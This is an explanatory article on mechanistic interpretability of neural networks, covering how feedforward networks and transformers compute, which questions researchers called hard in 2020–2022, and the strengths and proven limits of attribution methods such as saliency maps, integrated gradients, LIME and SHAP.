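# Understanding trained neural networks: the questions that looked intractable in the early 2020s, the methods of the time, and what later results changed

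## What is a trained feedforward network, and what would it mean to understand one?

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, with no loops. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The output is often a set of probabilities, such as one for each word that could come next. The function's output for a given input depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples and which then stay fixed. Image classifiers and the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are feedforward networks in this broad sense.

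Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but usually still cannot explain how the network does what it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find that explanation, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for it in the network's internal computation. In their survey of that branch, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to how people make networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

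### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The simplest nonlinear function, and perhaps the most common, is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, this neuron's output is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the output would be zero. The neuron's output for a particular input is called its activation, which changes from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

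A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs. If x is the list of inputs, the whole layer fits into one formula:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each row of the table W holds the weights of one neuron, b holds the biases, and h is the list of activations that goes on to the next layer.

Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers would be no more capable than one. Two such layers compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to one table of weights times x plus one list of biases, and each further layer can be merged in the same way.

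### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single weighted sum with a cut-off cannot do this. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two that call for a 1 sit diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line has both of them on one side and the other two corners on the other. Two hidden neurons are enough. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce the solution from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*:

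h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Saved to disk like a trained network, this network would be nine numbers: four weights of 1 into the hidden neurons, biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. A reader can compute any output from these numbers, but has to do some work to discover what the network does. Someone who knows only that "the output is 1 when exactly one input is on" can fill in the last column of the table without seeing the numbers or doing any arithmetic.

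The sentence also stays true when some numbers in the list change. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the output weight on h1 changes three of the nine numbers but leaves every output the same. Infinitely many lists fit the same description. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper on what counts as a good account of a network, good explanations "compress observations by exploiting regularities in data". Compression hardly matters for nine numbers, but it matters for billions because nobody can hold a list that long in mind.

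### How training sets the weights

A person worked out those nine numbers, but in practice such numbers are found by training, which starts from small random weights. A program runs the network forwards on an example, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the discrepancy as a single number, the loss. Backpropagation then computes, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change multiply along a path. For example, if y changes three times as fast as h, and the loss changes twice as fast as y, then the loss changes six times as fast as h.

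If one number in the hand-built network is wrong, so that the output weight on h2 is −1 instead of −2, the network returns 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs. It therefore computes "at least one input is on". For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 but should be 0. The loss, defined as the square of the difference, is 1. At this point the loss changes twice as fast as the output. The output changes by h2, which is 1, for each unit of the weight, so the loss changes at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2 per unit of the weight. The rate is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. A step of one tenth of the rate takes the weight from −1 to −1.2, and if nothing else changes, the output falls from 1 to 0.8.

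The weight that carries x1 into h2 is one layer further back, so its rate has more factors: 2 for how the loss changes with the output, −1 for how the output changes with h2, 1 for the ReLU (which passes positive numbers unchanged) and 1 for the value of x1. The product is −2, so training will raise this weight. The first three factors are the same for every weight that feeds h2, so the program computes them once and reuses them. It gets the rates for all the weights in a single pass by working backwards from the output to the input in this way.

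Real training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps, over many examples. In the case above, it would also push the output weight on h1 below its correct value of 1, and later examples such as (1, 0) would push it back up. No step of training assigns a role to a neuron. The designers choose the number and width of the layers, the nonlinear function, the loss, the data and the step size, but they don't specify that h2 should detect "both inputs on".

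Nor does the task settle the matter. Here is another network for the same problem:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

It too gives 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs. Both networks have a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't favor either, and where a run ends up depends on the random starting weights and the details of the training steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and compares studying them to natural science, in which people observe a system they did not design, make conjectures about it and try to refute them.

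### Images and language

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, keep the formula h = ReLU(Wx + b) but restrict W. Each neuron connects only to a small patch of the image, and neurons at different places share the same weights. A filter that covers three by three pixels of a greyscale image has nine weights and a bias, however large the image is. The rows of W are then almost entirely zeros, with the same nine weights shifted along from row to row.

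The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, departs further from the plain scheme. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting list of numbers, its embedding. The network then passes these lists through a stack of transformer blocks. A block has two parts, attention and a feedforward layer (also known as an MLP layer, for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes an update and adds it to what is already there. If r stands for the running vectors at all the token positions:

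r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus everything the earlier attention and feedforward layers have added, apart from some rescaling steps that Barez and colleagues leave out of their equations for simplicity. This is very useful for analyzing a transformer, because a sum can be split into its terms. After the last block, one more table of weights turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. The pass contains no loop, so to write a longer text, a program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again.

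Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight tables, which gives a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it (in a language model, that position and the ones before it). It turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The three tables are fixed after training, but the proportions depend on the text, so no one can tell from the weights alone how strongly one word influences another.

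The feedforward layer is more familiar. It handles each position separately and computes

MLP(r) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

which has exactly the form of the hand-built network, with W₁ in the place of the four 1s and W₂ in the place of (1, −2). The hidden layer in the middle is typically much wider than the residual stream. Many recent models use a gated function instead of ReLU, or split the layer into several "experts", without changing the general scheme.

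### Features and circuits

Single neurons are often a poor unit for analyzing a trained network, because many neurons in large networks respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

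The small network already has a feature that no single hidden neuron stands for, which is "exactly one on". Its hidden activations (h1, h2) are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) on the four inputs. The neuron h2 stands for "both on", while h1 − 2·h2 is 1 only when exactly one input is on, so that feature is a direction at an angle to both neurons. There is at least some reason to look at the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer one by one, since ReLU acts on each of them separately. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates, and a feature may lie in any direction.

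The literature has not settled on one definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of some concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In the small network, h2 meets this definition. Forcing it to zero on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and these need not match any human concept. If they are right, a researcher who has labelled every human concept in a network may still have missed part of what it represents.

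A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. More formally, Barez and colleagues treat the whole computation as a graph whose arrows show which value feeds into which, and define a circuit as part of that graph. The nodes can be features or components such as attention heads and feedforward layers. The path from x1 and x2 through h2 is a circuit for "both on", and the whole of this small network is a circuit for "exactly one on". In a language model, a circuit might connect a few heads and features spread across dozens of layers, while most of the network contributes little to the behaviour.

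### Four things "understanding" can mean

Someone who asks to understand a network may want an explanation of one prediction. For example, the small network returns 0 for the input (1, 1) because h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −2. That explanation is complete for that input, and a person contesting a single automated decision might want no more. It doesn't explain the network's output for (1, 0), where h2 contributes nothing.

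Someone who wants to understand a network may also want to know what its parts mean. In the small network, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is active when both are. These labels are correct, but they don't determine what the network computes. With output weights of 1 and −1, the same two neurons compute "at least one on", and with weights of 0 and 1 they compute "both on". A full dictionary of features would likewise leave out how the network combines them.

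We understand a network more fully if we can state its algorithm. Bereska and Gavves describe the ambition of mechanistic interpretability as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (an informal program written for human readers). For the hand-built network, that would be "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are". For the rival network, it would be "take the difference between the inputs and drop the sign". "Exactly one input is on" doesn't meet this standard, because it describes what both networks compute but not how.

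The two algorithms also lead to different predictions about new inputs. On the input (3, 0), which neither network was made for, the hand-built one has h1 = 3 and h2 = 2 and returns −1, while the rival returns 3. Testing on the original four inputs could not have revealed this difference. Barez and colleagues point out that two large models can likewise agree on every test when one relies on robust features of the problem and the other on a brittle shortcut, and that the difference may appear only once the model is in use.

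Prediction does not require any of the other kinds of understanding, though. Running a network on a new input predicts its output perfectly without explaining it. Someone with long experience of a model may also be able to predict its behaviour fairly well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to communicate "understanding which generalises". This rules out both a bare list of weights and an account that fits only a single case.

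The small network has a short description because people designed it to have one. Training does not guarantee that a network with billions of weights has one too. Barez and colleagues report recent work that casts doubt on whether human language can faithfully describe everything such networks compute. For some trained networks, people may be able to explain single outputs well and forecast behaviour decently even though no human-readable statement of the algorithm exists.

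## Which questions looked out of reach between 2020 and 2022?

Researchers who studied trained networks in the early 2020s mostly called their central questions hard or open, and few called any of them intractable. They meant different things by "hard". A few related problems are provably difficult or impossible to solve in general. For others, nobody had a method, the known methods worked only on small networks, or nobody could tell whether an answer was right.

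### What the optimists had found

The most hopeful account of the period was *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), from a team at OpenAI. It drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and made three claims about neural networks in general: features are the basic units, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The paper called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

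Their best evidence concerned neurons that detect curves. Images optimized to excite one of these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. Artificial curves excited it only near one orientation. As they rotated a photograph, the neuron stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They could also see in the weights how the network builds such a neuron. The weights from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer form a five-by-five grid, with strong positive values along the path of a curve, so the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve at each point of a longer one. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path. Neurons in later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. The team also set weights by hand to carry out this algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

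This is unusually thorough evidence about a small part of one network. It doesn't rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else, and the team didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for. They had only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks, mostly that curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature turned up in several image networks. They said they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Many of their colleagues doubted that networks contain meaningful features for things like ears or faces. Some thought that networks rely mainly on texture, and others that researchers had misread neurons that seemed meaningful.

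Research on language models also produced an encouraging result. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described attention heads that continue repeated text, which they named induction heads. If "Pot" was followed by "ters" earlier in a text, then when "Pot" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ters" and makes it a more likely prediction. The mechanism needs two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head in the second layer matches the current token against this information. If this account is right, the heads should also work on nonsense, and they did continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads in large models too, so they expected their methods to explain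 at least parts of those models.

### Methods that worked only on small networks

Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with at most two layers and no feedforward layers, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers. They left out feedforward layers partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of their work. Feedforward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Even the remaining third could not be fully understood without them, because many attention heads interact with feedforward layers. They thought the clearest way forward required neurons with individually readable meanings, but they had had limited success in finding any.

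The residual stream was another problem. A feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 of these layers have written to the stream and 25 more will read from it, so there are about 100 times as many neurons on each side as there are dimensions to pass information between them. Elhage and colleagues expected this to make the stream unusually hard to interpret. They wrote that they remained "a very long way" from being able to fully reverse-engineer large models.

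Size was also an obstacle for quite different methods. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) gave the example of ResNet, an image classifier with around 50 million parameters that performs about 100 billion operations on a single image. The paper reviewed three ways of approximating a network with a simpler model and marked all three as hard to scale. Linear approximations were slow to fit even for one input, decision trees became too complex when the network was deep, and extracted rules became too complicated to keep track of.

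Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* and likewise found that many successes in circuits research concerned toy models. Experts had sometimes needed many hours to explain how a network performs a very simple task. Networks designed to be readable also had trouble with scale. Capsule networks, which use groups of neurons to represent parts of an object, did very well on handwritten digits but had not become competitive on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs.

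### Problems without a method

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something cats and cars share, and found that it wasn't. They regarded such polysemantic neurons as a major challenge to their approach. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. They suspected that networks spread features over many neurons to save space, which they called superposition. They hoped it might be possible to "unfold" the neurons into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but they had no method for either. Räuker and colleagues still listed how and why these neurons form as an open question in 2022.

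Two of the ten "grand challenges" in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) are about designing networks in which each neuron stands for one concept. The best method the paper described could align a few neurons in one layer with concepts that people had chosen beforehand, but it left the other neurons in that layer unlabelled. Aligning a whole layer of 500 neurons would require sample images of 500 concepts, and doing this for every layer would also require a hierarchy that places simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in later layers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues thought it "almost impossible" to define this hierarchy by hand, since there could be thousands of concepts, and nobody knew how to automate it.

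When nobody supplies the concepts, the method has to learn them. This had worked for simple images such as faces or single objects. But on photographs of house numbers, one such network learned only stroke-like shapes that people could not interpret, although most of the objects in the photographs were digits. Rudin and colleagues noted that even when a layer had readable concepts, the step from those concepts to the final answer often remained a black box.

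Other researchers tried to divide trained networks into modules by analyzing the pattern of weights or by grouping neurons by how they relate to inputs and outputs. Räuker and colleagues judged that these attempts had very limited success.

By November 2022, researchers were discussing obstacles that would remain even after superposition was dealt with. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), by the interpretability team at Conjecture, a London company, summarizes these discussions, which included participants from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. One worry was that a feature might not be a direction. Two sets of activations that point the same way but differ in strength could represent different things, in which case a label that was right in one context would be wrong in another.

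The participants also disagreed about what there was to find. Some expected clearly identifiable features and circuits. The opposite extreme was the view that networks learn only dense correlations, which nobody can reduce to features that humans understand. If large models were like that, better methods for finding features would not help much, and researchers might do better to model a network's behaviour at a higher level. Most participants expected large transformers to fall between the two extremes.

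### No way to check an answer

In 2020 researchers had no shared standard for judging an explanation of a network. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this and quoted the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who had said of interpretability, "I don't think we even have the right definitions." Some researchers wanted a benchmark that would score each method, and others wanted to measure whether explanations help the people who use them. Olah and colleagues preferred the standards of natural science, by which anyone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They accepted that this rigor applied only to tiny parts of a network, and that it was very difficult to make reliably true statements about a whole one.

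Räuker and colleagues were harsher, calling the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". One of their main reasons was that researchers often treated hypotheses as conclusions. If an image that activates a neuron looks like a dog, the idea that the neuron detects dogs is only a hypothesis until it leads to a prediction that holds up on other inputs. They also complained that many papers showed a method's best cases without reporting how it performed on randomly chosen neurons or tasks. This can make a method look better than it is and favors methods that explain only simple things. The field had no widely accepted benchmark and had produced few tools that engineers could use.

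These criticisms were about how people did the research. Räuker and colleagues did not conclude that networks are impossible to understand, and they considered a full algorithmic account of a network an ambitious but potentially very valuable goal. They favored tests in which researchers plant a known flaw in a network and measure how well a method helps people find it. Conjecture's summary describes a similar idea, converting a program directly into a network's weights so that researchers know the correct explanation in advance.

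Such tests need a right answer to compare with, and often there isn't one. Rudin and colleagues gave the example of a network that predicts a material's properties from its structure. Often even materials scientists do not know which patterns matter, so they cannot say whether the network has found them. Photographs are easier, but the people who label them usually name the objects and ignore things like lighting or the style of the furniture. If a method discovers one of these unlabelled concepts, the test may not count it as a success.

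Räuker and colleagues raised the related difficulty that a language model may contain information that its output does not reflect. For example, it may repeat the claim that bats are blind even though it contains the information that they are not. By definition, nobody can detect this from the model's behaviour alone. Räuker and colleagues were also cautious about using gradients (the rates of change computed by backpropagation) to find where a network stores a fact, because gradients cannot directly show that the location causes the output.

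### What had been proved

Proofs played a smaller part in these assessments. Rudin and colleagues cited a proof about decision trees, which are charts of questions that lead to a prediction. It showed that finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Still, by 2021, programs could find optimal trees for thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes, if the trees were small enough.

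A proof that Räuker and colleagues cited is closer to the study of networks. It shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the separate factors behind unlabeled data unless researchers make assumptions about both the model and the data. More computing power would not help, because the data alone do not determine which factors are the right ones. Neither proof establishes how much computation it takes to explain an existing network, which is a separate question in complexity theory.

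### The case for building a different model

Rudin and colleagues doubted that people should rely on explanations of black boxes for important decisions. They recommended using interpretable models wherever possible, meaning models whose designers restrict their form from the start so that people can follow them. An explanation added afterwards is usually a simpler approximation of the original model. If it matched the original in every case, people could use it instead. Since it doesn't, a strange result may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation, and the user can't easily tell which.

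One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes and influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions in the United States. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model in which race was important, and concluded that it was important in COMPAS too. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference faulty, though they add that nobody outside the company knows how COMPAS depends on race. The program can require more than 130 variables, yet it seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them.

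Rudin and colleagues reject the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. On tables of meaningful variables, such as age and medical history, most methods perform about equally well. Many problems may also have a large number of different models with almost the same accuracy, which makes it more likely that at least one is readable. For images, they point to a network that recognizes 200 kinds of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those in training photographs of that species. The network's accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary networks.

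Their argument is strong for tabular data but weaker for large networks. A classifier with 200 possible answers is very different from a model like GPT-3, which can continue almost any text, and their own challenges show how much of a supposedly readable network was still opaque. The advice to build something else also doesn't help someone who has to assess a black box already in use.

### The assessments, question by question

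Some questions were hard in more than one way, and for two of them, the doubts at the time were about only part of the question.

| Question | Who held it to be hard, and when | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Why does one neuron respond to apparently unrelated things? | Olah and colleagues, 2020; Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | No method known |
| Can researchers separate a layer's activity into readable features? | Rudin and colleagues, 2021; Conjecture, 2022 | No method known, except for simple images; no way to check an answer |
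| Where does a network store a fact, and does knowing the place help to change it? | Räuker and colleagues, 2022, about searches that use gradients | No way to check an answer |
| Can researchers trace a computation through a large network? | Elhage and colleagues, 2021; Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | Worked only on small networks |
| Does anyone understand a trained network completely? | Olah and colleagues, 2020; Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Worked only on small networks, or on small parts of larger ones |
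| Can researchers divide a network's weights into separate mechanisms? | Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | No method known that worked well |
| Can a network's internals reveal what it does not say? | Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | No way to check an answer |
| Is explaining a network computationally intractable? | Rudin and colleagues, 2021, and Räuker and colleagues, 2022, about related problems | Proven hard or impossible, for the related problems |
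| How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right? | Olah and colleagues, 2020; Rudin and colleagues, 2021; Räuker and colleagues, 2022 | No way to check an answer |

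## Which methods were available then, and what could each show?

By 2022, researchers had about a dozen established methods for studying a trained network. Some explain a single prediction by tracing it to parts of the input or to training examples, mostly without examining how the network works inside. Others examine or alter the network's neurons and layers. Researchers still use most of these methods, though often for narrower purposes than people first hoped.

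The hand-built network that detects whether exactly one input is on is a good test case because we already know how it works. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and returns y = h1 − 2·h2.

### Which parts of the input mattered

The simplest method uses backpropagation to compute how an output changes with each input, instead of how the loss changes with each weight. To explain an image classifier's prediction, a researcher computes this gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass and displays the result as a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a slight change would most alter the score of the predicted class.

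At (1, 1), the small network's gradient with respect to each input is −1, so a slight increase in either input lowers the output. This holds only for small changes. If the same rate applied to large ones, setting both inputs to 0 would raise the output by 2, but the output stays at 0.

Saliency maps of real networks also tend to be noisy, which Dao and Lee listed as the method's main drawback. Several variants give cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. GradCAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map of regions.

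A gradient can also be zero for an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image:

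attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. From 0 to 2, the gradient of f is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Completeness is useful when the output is a quantity that people want to divide up, such as an insurance premium. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognizes the object by its black parts.

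Sundararajan and colleagues also required that two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving its output weight should therefore leave the attributions unchanged. The requirement makes sense for assigning credit, but it means integrated gradients cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, doesn't need access to the network's weights. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by hiding some of the words in a sentence, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They depend on how LIME alters the input, and they are only as good as the linear model's fit to the network around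 that input.

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a baseline, which usually comes from the training data rather than a single input. It then switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Since the change can depend on which features are already switched on, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Seven features have only 128 on-off combinations, so a program can run all of them. For an image with 10,000 pixels, it can run only a small sample, and many of the combinations look nothing like the training data.

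The two approaches can disagree even on very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Averaging over orders gives each input 1/2, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last input changes from its baseline value, and each input comes last in one of the two orders. They say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

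For the small network at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both methods assign each input zero, even though switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. In SHAP's calculation, the first input switched on raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each input averages zero over the two possible orders. Along the straight line from the baseline, the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which also averages zero. Any complete method that treats the two inputs alike must give this answer, because the output is 0 at both ends and the attributions must therefore sum to zero.

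Barez and colleagues describe SHAP, LIME and saliency methods as scalable and widely used for debugging. They recommend these methods for initial audits but don't consider them sufficient for understanding what happens inside the network. By then, researchers had also found reasons to doubt what the methods showed about inputs.

### Tests that damaged trust in these methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change drastically as the learned weights are replaced.

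Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map even after all the weights were random, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. With integrated gradients, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when signs were included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

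Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained networks on these images until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set. The networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation on such a network still marked most of a digit as relevant. Integrated gradients also left the digit's shape visible, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

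Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplying the gradient by the input, which integrated gradients and several similar methods approximately do. The image then shows through even if the gradient is random. They also found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. People are likely to find such a map convincing because it highlights the object's edges, where they would look themselves.

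Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The check can rule out a map that ignores the weights, but it can't support that conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as something to run before using a method, not as a final verdict.

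Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods contradict each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words.

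On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels in practically unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but they ranked a small number of labelled regions instead of individual pixels.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For f(x) at x = 2, the gradient gives 0 and integrated gradients gives 1, and both are correct answers to different questions. On data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs did not. This is consistent with the pairs answering different questions, since only the methods in the second pair multiply by the input.

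Users rarely know which question they are asking. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work how they resolved them. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favorite method, five had no way to resolve them, and only two used some measure of accuracy. The sample is small, but it suggests that in practice the choice of method may determine the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried to reduce the disagreement by training networks so that different methods give similar explanations of them, but similar explanations aren't necessarily correct.

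The strongest negative result is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose someone wants to know whether raising one feature, such as a credit score, would raise the output or lower it, and has only the attributions to go on. The theorem shows that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing. More precisely, let the sensitivity be the worst-case chance of detecting an effect that is there, and the specificity the worst-case chance of not reporting one that isn't. Then

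specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip already achieves equality, with 1/2 for each.

Two functions of a single feature show why:

g(x) = x

k(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions g and k are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, g is rising and k is falling. The attribution compares the input with a distant baseline, while the user wants to know what happens near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two local behaviours, there are models with those behaviours that get the same attribution.

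The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions that behave as required near the input and differently elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood the user is asking about, which it nearly always does.

This result covers the worst case and leaves open whether trained networks are usually this misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple polynomial functions, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied each feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images they were also close to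 guessing. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities SHAP computes) to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. This inference can fail, as it does for the small network at (1, 1), where both inputs get zero even though both affect the output.

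Attribution methods still have several uses. For linear models, most of them correctly identify the model. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Complete methods can still be used to divide the difference from a baseline among the features, since completeness guarantees this.

To answer the question about local changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again. In their experiments, they used 20 runs per feature to find the right answer. At that rate, a loan application with ten features would need only 200 runs, but an image with 10,000 pixels would need 200,000, and changing one pixel at a time would miss the effect of changing many together.

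More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) showed that when inputs are correlated, a ranking of all of them can't be both faithful to each network and stable from one network to another, because equally accurate networks may rely on either of two inputs that carry nearly the same information. The argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a version that a proof-checking program has verified. The proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

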